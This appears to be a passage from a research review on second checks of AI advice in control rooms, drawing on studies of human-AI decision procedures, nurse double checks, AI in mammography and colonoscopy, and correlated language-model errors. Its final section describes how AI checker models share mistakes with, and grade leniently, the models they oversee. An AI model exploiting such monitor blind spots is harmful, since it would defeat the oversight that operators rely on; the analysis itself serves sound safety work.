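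Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the usual design with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI judge the same case, and neither sees the other's answer.
2. If the answers match, that answer is the decision.
3. If they differ, another person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and that judgement decides.

With two possible answers, this amounts to a majority vote among two people and the AI, except that the second person votes only when needed.

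The comparison used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, about 150 of whom were doctors judging medical images. The judgements covered skin lesions, growths in colonoscopy videos, possible deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and the chance that an offender would be arrested again. The AI was right in 77% of cases. The researchers simulated the tree by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI and working out what the tree would have decided for every pair. They then compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

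The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. It needed the second person in 22% of cases for book reviews and in 49% for spotting fake hotel reviews. In 16 further comparisons where the AI explained its answers, the tree did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three. Those three were all hotel review experiments, in which people working alone did little better than guessing.

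The second person's skill mattered a lot. When the first person was a weak performer, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points if the second person was strong, but did one point worse than AI advice if the second person was weak. A control room that used the tree would therefore do best to save its most skilled analyst for disagreements.

### Why people used the advice badly

The methods differ only in how they settle disagreements between a person and the AI:

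| When the person and the AI disagreed | Person who saw the AI's advice | Second person in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer agreed with the AI | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer rejected the AI's | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. Berger and colleagues describe this with signal detection theory. The hit rate is the share of right advice that people follow, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong advice they follow, counting only cases where the person and the AI disagreed. The averages in the table give a hit rate of 34% and a false alarm rate of 20%, so d′ is about 0.4, compared with about 2.2 for the analyst in the earlier calculation. The people in these datasets could barely tell right advice from wrong.

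The tree avoids this problem because nobody has to assess the advice. Suppose people are right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent. Let H be the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. The chance that each method reaches the right answer is then:

Tree: ha + h(1−a)h + (1−h)ah

Advised person: ha + h(1−a)(1−F) + (1−h)aH

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right, and the other two cover disagreements. In the tree, the second person's own accuracy, h, replaces both 1−F and H. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and the averages above apply, the tree is right 82.6% of the time and the advised person 75.4%. The model correctly predicted which method would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons with real data.

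### A weakness where a second analyst matters most

The main purpose of a second analyst in a control room is to catch wrong advice, but the tree gains its accuracy by accepting right advice. When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people with advice, and also less accurate than people working alone. Cases that mislead the AI tend to mislead people too, so the second person often agreed with the AI. When the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, the tree accepts the answer without asking anyone else.

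The AI was right 77% of the time, so over all cases the tree gains about 8 points on right answers and loses about 2.7 on wrong ones. Advice to one person would therefore be better if acting on a wrong answer did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This threshold rises with the AI's accuracy if people keep rejecting right advice at the same rate. But in the earlier grid calculation, the operator accepted every right recommendation, so a tree would have nothing to gain when the AI was right.

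The tree can also do worse than the AI alone. If the AI is right 98% of the time, each person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the tree is right only 90% of the time, because two mistaken people can outvote the AI. A supervisor with a very accurate adviser needs someone who can find a specific fault in a recommendation, not just cast a vote.

Every question in the datasets also had two possible answers, only one of them right, whereas several remedies may work on a congested grid. The tree's second person gave a judgement without knowing that there was a dispute, but an analyst called in to break a tie would know, and might judge differently.

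In at least three datasets, people recorded their own answer before they saw the AI's and could then revise it. They were reluctant to revise, which is a reason for caution about the judge-first order. Recording an answer first preserves the analyst's independent view but does not make the analyst good at choosing between that view and the AI's.

### AI suggestions in a simulated control room

In the experiments closest to a control room, participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. Of these, 23 followed written procedures on a screen, and the other 25 had the same procedures and a box with an AI's suggestions.

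The AI consisted of two systems. A probabilistic model of the plant forecast the next ten minutes and recommended a range for each control setting. A separately trained system then proposed an exact value for the setting. If that value fell outside the range, the participant saw only the range. This simple automatic cross-check cannot catch an error in the range itself.

Each participant dealt with three faults. In the first, the automatic control of a tank's pressure failed. In the second, the tank's main nitrogen supply failed and the participant had to switch to a slow backup. Only a field worker could repair the third, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime.

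| Mean time in seconds | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control: first action | 276 | 107 |
| Pressure control: correct adjustment | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply: first action | 267 | 63 |
| Nitrogen supply: correct adjustment | 361 | 155 |
| Cooling fault: first action | 190 | 117 |
| Cooling fault: correct adjustment | 788 | 680 |

The AI saved more than three minutes on each step of the nitrogen fault, which would be very valuable in the grid emergency. The time differences were statistically significant for both of these steps and for the first action in the pressure fault, but not for the cooling fault. Times also varied widely within the AI group.

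Mietkiewicz and colleagues give only weak evidence for their conclusion that the AI reduced workload. The overall score on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups, and only frustration was clearly lower with the AI. Heart rates were also lower, but the difference was borderline significant.

Participants with the AI scored lower when the researchers questioned them during the scenarios about what was happening in the plant. Yet when participants rated their own awareness afterwards, the groups did not differ significantly. Operators may not notice that they have lost track of a process while following good suggestions, so a control room cannot rely on them to report it.

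Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used the same simulator and almost the same group sizes, so their results are probably a further analysis of the same experiment. The AI group was faster, followed the procedures more accurately and set off fewer alarms, but outcomes for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were much the same in both groups. In the third scenario, the kind of emergency where people most need advice, many alarms sounded at once, and the AI group's accuracy fell while its reported workload rose.

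The researchers treated the AI's suggested settings as the best response, so these experiments do not measure how people handle wrong advice. Participants' faster first actions with AI advice would be dangerous if the advice were wrong, because a participant who acts after 63 seconds leaves a checker very little time.

Abbas and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a participant would fail, based on alarms, plant readings and the participant's actions. It was 95.8% accurate in the scenario with many alarms. A control room could use such a model to bring in an on-call analyst, since an overloaded supervisor may not think to telephone. It would probably not help with the out-of-date breaker record in the grid example, because the supervisor's behaviour would look normal.

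### What participants did with the suggestions

The same research group recorded the errors of 92 participants, including some who had no AI and worked from paper or on-screen procedures. Several people did not immediately notice the AI's suggestion, and others skipped crucial steps or forgot to press the button that acknowledged it (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*).

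Many participants preferred the written procedure. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow the procedure thoroughly, so they relied on it when they could not check it. Participants who tried to follow both at once sometimes saw conflicts between the two, became confused and stopped using the AI.

In the third scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and leave the others, but none of them did. A second analyst will be in a similar position in an emergency, with a message that competes with dozens of alarms. An instruction to ignore the AI's output until the analyst has recorded a judgement could fail in the same way. Hiding the output on the analyst's screen would be more reliable.

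### Advice under time pressure

According to *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI, there is robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance. The paper tests its measure by comparing people who have one hour for a coding task with people who have four, and both limits are far longer than a grid emergency.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) consider the earlier evidence mixed, because in some experiments people relied less on automation under time pressure. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each session had a time limit.

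The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of the assessments with AI, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a genetic test. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the rate was higher when the AI was wrong. Some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, which the study could not measure because no group judged the images twice without AI.

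Time pressure did not make these changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts' estimates moved closer to the AI's. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

The timing of AI advice may explain some of the mixed evidence. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) summarise two experiments. In one, participants saw the AI's prediction at the start, and they were better at moving away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In the other, participants saw the AI's recommendation after making a decision, and they were more likely to accept it when they had more time. In both experiments, participants with less time stayed closer to the first answer, whether it was the AI's or their own.

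A third experiment in their summary compared the two orders. Under time pressure, participants who saw the AI's recommendation before deciding were faster than those who saw it afterwards, and were about as accurate. None of the three experiments used experts.

Mastrianni and colleagues then tested 35 clinicians on 12 simulated cases of injured children. A recording described each case for about a minute and a half, and the clinicians had another 30 seconds to decide which treatments the child needed. In some cases the screen also summarised the information as it arrived, and in others it added a recommendation at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

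The odds of a right decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no AI. The summary alone made no significant difference. However, the answers clinicians settled on before seeing any recommendation were more often right in the recommendation cases than in the summary-only cases (64% against 55%), so the recommendations probably do not explain the whole gain.

In a third of the decisions, clinicians had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. When they did see it, they rarely changed their answers. When the recommendation was correct, 15 wrong answers became right and 51 stayed wrong. When it was wrong, only two right answers became wrong and 29 stayed right. Judging first protected the clinicians from wrong advice but also made them ignore correct advice, as in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed.

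More time does not guarantee better use of advice either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake deliberated for longer yet accepted more wrong advice, though this last effect was only a trend.

### After weeks of use

All of these experiments measured people over one or a few sessions, but a second analyst might work with the same AI for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of advice from algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour as they gained experience with the tool.

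Wang and Baiocchi split the total effect of advice into two parts that a single average hides. The immediate effect is the change when a person first receives advice, and the habituation effect is the further change from having received it on every earlier case. If advice raised an analyst's accuracy by 5 points on the first day but habituation lowered it by 8, the total effect would be a loss of 3 points, while a one-day experiment would show a gain of 5. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares someone who loses the advice after long use with someone who never had it. In a control room, this would measure how past use of the AI changes staff performance when the AI fails.

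Over time, people may accept more AI advice without checking it, or tire of alerts and ignore them. They may also learn when the AI is reliable and adjust their trust, but only if they find out when it was wrong. An analyst whose AI adviser almost never fails has few chances to learn this. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) proposes a model in which judges follow an algorithm's recommendations more readily when they see them for a larger share of cases. Workload and low trust also affect their response in the model. This is a hypothesis about judges and does not measure what happens in control rooms.

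A common way to test advice is to switch it on for some cases and off for others. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can bias the result, because experience with the AI also changes how people work on cases without it. They propose that some staff always receive advice, some never do, and the rest start or stop on staggered dates. This design gives a less precise estimate, which is a serious problem for a control room with only a few analysts. It also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial, but companies may update an AI adviser several times a year.

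One-session results are therefore weak evidence about how an analyst will perform on the hundredth shift with the AI. Judging first has two practical advantages over such a period. The analyst practices on every case, which Bainbridge's argument about fading skills suggests is worthwhile. Managers also get a record of what the analyst thought before seeing the AI's answer, so they can track the analyst's own accuracy and notice if it declines.

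### Ten minutes and one minute

In the grid emergency, the second analyst has time to make a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. The alarm comes at 14:00, and by 14:02 the analyst records which breakers the maintenance crew's log lists as open, which lines are overloaded and which remedy looks best. The screen then shows the AI's recommendation. The analyst has until 14:04 to simulate it using the recorded breaker positions, while the supervisor can still order the power station to cut its output.

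The experiments suggest that an analyst who has already proposed a remedy should not have to choose between it and the AI's, because people tend to keep an answer they have already given. The analyst should instead report whether the AI's action overloads another line or is based on a wrong breaker position. Disagreement alone is weak evidence that the AI is wrong, because the AI was right in about three out of five disagreements in the datasets Berger and colleagues used.

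A third person who starts work at 14:04 has only four minutes to settle a dispute before the last chance to switch. To use the tree, a control room would need both people to start at 14:00, and would lose the benefit of calling the second only when needed.

If the line would disconnect after one minute, the analyst would not have time to make an assessment and then compare it with the AI's. The clinicians had about two minutes, and in a third of decisions they moved on before they saw the recommendation. Reading the AI's answer first is faster but makes the analyst more likely to accept it, so the check should be one factual question that the control room has chosen in advance. For a switching action, the question could be whether the breakers involved are in the positions the AI assumes.

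The analyst then has to do the independent work before the emergency. At the start of the shift, and after every maintenance job, the analyst would compare the grid database with the crew's log and correct the record. During the emergency, the analyst would only check that the breakers in the recommendation are on the list of confirmed positions. None of these experiments tested such an arrangement. The control room also needs a rule, set in advance, for whether to switch a breaker that is not on the list, because there will be no time to telephone the crew.

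## Double checks in hospital practice

Hospitals have the largest counts of second checks in routine work. Nurses check each other's medicines every day, and in many countries two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). Researchers can therefore measure what a second check achieves on ordinary days, which they could not do with the rare emergencies at nuclear plants. However, most hospital staff have more time than control room operators do. A mammogram can wait until the next day, and many medicines can wait a few minutes.

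### Two nurses and one syringe

Before a nurse gives certain medicines, a second nurse has to confirm the drug, the dose and the preparation. Johanna Westbrook, a patient safety researcher in Sydney, led a study, published in 2021, that tested whether this prevents errors. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) summarises it. Trained observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts, without knowing which doses the nurses had double-checked.

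Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. The second nurse was supposed to verify each step without hearing the details from the first. Nurses did this for 36 doses (1%). For 3,296 doses (92.5%), one nurse told the other at least one of the details, which made the check a primed one. For the remaining 231 doses, they skipped the check or part of it.

The reviewer counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital rules as an error, apart from timing, so the error rates are high. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 doses were available for comparison, so the study can't rule out a moderate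 benefit. It also can't show whether independent checks work, because the nurses did so few of them.

The other 1,577 doses did not need a second check, but nurses asked for one in 416 cases. Those 416 doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower. Almost all of these checks were primed too. Less experienced nurses asked more often, so nurses may have sought help when they were unsure. Nurses also asked more often when they were not multitasking, and the calmer conditions may explain some of the difference in errors despite the adjustment.

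The hospital had a detailed policy and a flow chart of each nurse's role, but its nurses did independent checks only 1% of the time. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses depart from such policies. The reasons included interruptions, time pressure, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse free. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode audits increased the number of checks, but few studies evaluated these measures well. Studies also often counted a check as done when a second nurse had signed for it, which does not show whether that nurse reached a separate judgement.

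A control room that relies on a written instruction to judge before seeing the AI's recommendation should expect similar results, which is another reason to hide the recommendation until the analyst has entered a judgement. The software should also log when the analyst entered the judgement and when the recommendation appeared, because a record of approval alone would not show whether the check was independent.

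### When nurses do check independently

Westbrook's team later compared single checks with independent double checks in a randomised trial, a comparison that ordinary practice could not provide. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports that 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in 41 pairs in a simulated ward, where the researchers had planted errors in the medicines. Each pair did some of the work with single checks and some with independent double checks, in random order. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%.

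Two nurses who each miss 33.7% of errors would both miss 11.4% if their misses were unrelated, but the pairs in the trial missed 22.3%. By the earlier formula, that implies a correlation φ of about 0.49, almost exactly the value that halved the gain from a second analyst. But the formula assumes that people check as carefully in pairs as they do alone, and the trial gives reason to doubt that.

Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. These nurses caught 67% of errors with independent double checks and 73% with single checks, although the difference could be due to chance. Shared blind spots alone could not make double checks worse than single checks, because two people who always miss the same errors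 still catch as many as one would alone. Among more experienced nurses, independent double checks raised the share of errors caught from 63.2% to 82.5%.

Westbrook's article states that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs than alone. This seems to refer to each nurse's own performance, since the pairs together caught more errors. A control room that hires a second analyst should make the same distinction by testing whether the supervisor's own detection rate falls once the analyst is there.

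An earlier trial, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018), also found a benefit. It randomised 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks in a simulated case with planted errors. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs found the errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs, so most pairs in both groups missed them. In some double-checking pairs, the first nurse had doubts and the second wrongly reassured or hurried them. A second analyst could do the same to a supervisor who is right to hesitate.

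Westbrook, who leads a coalition that wants to end mandatory double checks, argues that nurses should decide when they need one. The article cites a US children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors, deaths and length of stay did not rise. However, the unit counted errors that staff had reported, which leaves out any they did not notice. ECRI's *Independent Double Checks* argues that the practice is worth the effort if staff use it judiciously and properly. Halligan (2025) describes a more direct test, a five-year UK programme that will develop a safe way for one nurse to check medicines alone, then compare costs and harm in a trial.

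Letting the person at the bedside decide whether to ask for a second check works only when that person feels unsure, and the supervisor in the grid example would not have felt unsure. A control room could make the second check optional for routine switching, but it would then need another way to trigger a check when an error looks normal. It could, for example, require one whenever maintenance crews have worked on the equipment that day.

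### Medicines in an emergency

The hospital case closest to a control room is a resuscitation, where staff prescribe, prepare and give several drugs within minutes. Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues (2019), in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, filmed 15 teams of two doctors and two nurses as they treated a mannequin representing a baby with either a prolonged seizure or a suspected bloodstream infection. The teams gave 180 doses and made errors in 52 of them, with at least one error in every session. A panel of five clinicians rated 22 of the errors as moderate or severe. The teams noticed only two of the 52 errors after giving the drug.

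The worst error happened after doctors ordered 32 mg of the sedative thiopentone, to be prepared in two doses. A nurse read the dose of a different drug on the line above, 160 mg, and prepared that amount twice, so the "baby" received 320 mg. A second nurse who read the order without being told the dose could have caught the mistake.

The second-worst error was in the order itself. A doctor looked up calcium chloride, picked the dose for the wrong condition and wrote it down, and the team gave almost nine times the right amount. A nurse who compared the syringe with the chart would have found that they matched. To find the error, someone would have had to check the dose in the reference book. The nurse could have worked independently of the colleague who filled the syringe, but both would have trusted the same wrong order, just as the second analyst and the AI adviser may both trust the breaker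 database.

There were eight errors in drug orders and 40 in preparing or giving the drug, but the order errors were more severe on average, at 5.1 on a ten-point scale compared with 3.1. The numbers are small and come from one hospital, where the participants knew the purpose of the study. Still, if the earliest mistakes do the most harm, a second analyst with only a minute should check the facts behind a recommendation before checking whether the operator has carried it out correctly.

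### Two radiologists and a way to settle disputes

In screening mammography, unlike most medication rounds, two people judge separately and a third step settles their disagreements. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German programme, in which two radiologists independently examine each woman's images and, if necessary, the case goes to a consensus conference or arbitration. The arrangement resembles the confirmation tree in the laboratory comparisons, with radiologists in place of the AI and the volunteers. A false objection also does little harm, because one radiologist's doubt leads to a discussion before anyone calls the woman back for tests.

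Reading everything twice takes a lot of work to find about five cancers per 1,000 women. Several screening programmes have therefore tested whether AI can take over some of the second readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD kept the AI independent by not showing its results to the radiologists. An examination went to the consensus conference if the AI's score was above a set limit, even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious.

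This design let the researchers compare combinations of readers on the same women. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. Two radiologists plus AI did better than two radiologists alone. The AI could add something as a third reader because it judged separately and had a fixed route for raising an objection.

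### The MASAI trial

The largest randomised test, the Swedish trial MASAI, used AI differently. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,915 women either to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's output, so their readings were not independent of it.

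Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the latest results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. An interval cancer is diagnosed after a clear screening, before the next round or within two years. These cancers matter because they include those the readers missed.

| MASAI result | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
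| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' screen readings | 44.2% fewer | baseline |

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to one reader. If the rest went to two, radiologists made about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, or 45% fewer, which is close to the actual reduction in work.

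The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the rate was not appreciably higher, and it did. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the AI group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might have caused symptoms only much later or never. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

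Observational studies in other countries had similar results. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with a similar share of women called back. Radiologists in Denmark found more cancers after they started using AI, while raising fewer false alarms and doing a third less reading. These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the groups may differ in other ways.

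MASAI is good evidence that not every case needs a second human reader if an AI with a known track record can pick out the risky ones. It doesn't directly support calling a control room's second analyst only when the AI adviser reports low confidence. The AI in MASAI sorted images, and a radiologist still examined every one. A control room's adviser would be deciding how closely people should check its own recommendation, and with the out-of-date breaker record it would report no unusual risk.

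Even in mammography, the AI's score misses many interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the same product on Norwegian data. The older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. The newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but left the second almost unchanged at 44.5%. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the women who later had an interval cancer would have had only one reader. Some of those cancers were probably not visible at the time, so a second reader could not have found all of them.

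Control rooms can adopt a set procedure for handling disagreements more easily than they can adopt the sorting, but they can't convene a conference in four minutes. The grid company would have to decide in advance how to respond when the analyst and the AI disagree. For example, if the analyst reports that a breaker is not in the position the AI assumed, the supervisor orders the power station to cut its output, and they discuss the disagreement afterwards.

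### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would become cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen in real time. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of how well doctors perform without this help once they are used to it.

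Four centres introduced the AI in late 2021, after which the date of each examination determined whether doctors used it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. After adjustment for patients and doctors, the odds of finding one were 31% lower in the later period.

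This is the kind of loss that Gan and Gan's model of fading skill predicts, but the study was observational, and Zhou raises several objections. It is unclear whether patients in the later period were assigned at random to examinations without AI. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. They also had too few examinations to compare each doctor with their own earlier record. The patients differed between the two periods too, although one difference cannot explain the loss. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the detection rate because doctors find adenomas more often in men. The average number of advanced adenomas did not change.

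A possible mechanism is that doctors search the screen less when AI is helping them. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on. This habit could persist on days when they work without the AI.

Later studies found less cause for concern. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

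| Share of examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty extended only as far as 24% lower odds, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely. But they had gained nothing from the AI and may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The study lasted more than three years, so ordinary learning could also have hidden a small loss.

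A Japanese study also found that doctors' detection without AI held up over three years, and the best of them kept improving. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that doctors in the study found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that the AI's marks draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The study did not randomise patients, so those examined without AI may have been more likely to have cancer, although the letter describes the groups as well matched. If the suggestion is right, an AI adviser could weaken a second analyst's search while the adviser is in use, before any skill has faded.

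Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish and Norwegian results may both be correct. When the researchers measured them, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once doctors work unaided again.

That would help a hospital that can spread recovery over many patients, but not a control room where the AI fails during a storm. The Norwegian figures average each doctor's results over the months after removal, which could hide a poor first week. The second analyst in the grid emergency has no week to readjust. An analyst who has had the AI on every shift would also have less recent practice than the Polish doctors, whose detection fell even though they had been working without AI on some days. Regular shifts without the AI would show how the analyst performs on the first unaided case, provided that managers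 record those first cases separately.

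## Checkers that share a model family with the system they review

A control room could use another AI model as its checker. The model would be on duty every shift and finish its check in seconds, so the supervisor in the grid emergency would still have time to order the power station to cut its output. But the earlier formula for joint misses applies to machines as well as people. If the checking model is wrong on the same cases as the AI adviser, it will approve the adviser's mistakes, and the supervisor will trust them more.

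Most measurements of this problem come from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answering exam questions or writing code. These figures show how related models tend to behave, but a grid adviser may be a different kind of system, so a control room would have to measure its own adviser and checker.

### Why two models make the same mistake

Companies train language models on overlapping parts of the public internet, so each model can separately learn a misconception that is common there. Companies also refine their models in similar ways, for example by training them on people's ratings of their answers. Models in one family share even more, because a company may build several products from one base model. Even unrelated models fail on the same questions because some questions are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory of separately written programs.

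When the adviser and the checker are both wrong but recommend different breakers, the staff see the disagreement and know that something needs attention. If both recommend the same wrong breaker, the checker's answer looks like confirmation.

### How researchers measure shared mistakes

Simply counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score called CAPA:

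CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on 1.3%, for a chance agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 83%, they exceed chance by 17.7 points out of a possible 34.7, so their CAPA is about 0.5. A score of 0 means that they agree no more often than unrelated models would, and 1 is the maximum.

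CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, but the correlation φ does not. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that lean very slightly towards different options do not count as opposites. CAPA equals φ on yes-or-no questions if the two models are equally accurate and each puts all its probability on one answer per question.

### Judges that favour similar models

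Goel and colleagues tested whether models judge similar models more leniently. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions from 14 fields in their own words. Nine models then marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers measured similarity separately, from the models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions.

Every judge model gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

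Part of the 0.84 correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher marks. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. This is probably because a judge without an answer key compares an answer with what it would have said, so a mistake that both models make looks correct. The study shows only an association, and Goel and colleagues point out that proving a cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

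An AI checker would be in the same position if it assessed the adviser's recommendation from its own knowledge. It would do better if it could test the recommendation against something external, such as a simulation. Goel and colleagues note that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks where checking a solution is easier than producing one.

They also grouped 130 models from a public leaderboard by accuracy and measured how similar each one was to models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend. As advisers improve, their remaining errors become harder for people to find, and this evidence suggests that other models also become less likely to catch them.

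### What another developer's name guarantees

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

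A random-choice baseline underestimates how often unrelated models give the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) addresses this by estimating a separate baseline for each question from how often other models' wrong answers coincide.

Kim and colleagues then examined which pairs of models agreed most. On the second leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On the first, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while agreement was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Two strong models from different companies can therefore share more mistakes than two average models from the same company.

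Models from different companies can also be closely related. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A control room that buys its adviser and its checker from different suppliers should ask each one which base model its product uses.

Kim and colleagues also found that using one model's answers as the standard for judging others overrated models less accurate than that model, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A weak AI checker would therefore object to correct recommendations from a stronger adviser.

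### Forecasts from three companies

Control-room decisions often depend on judging what will happen next, unlike exam questions, which have known answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

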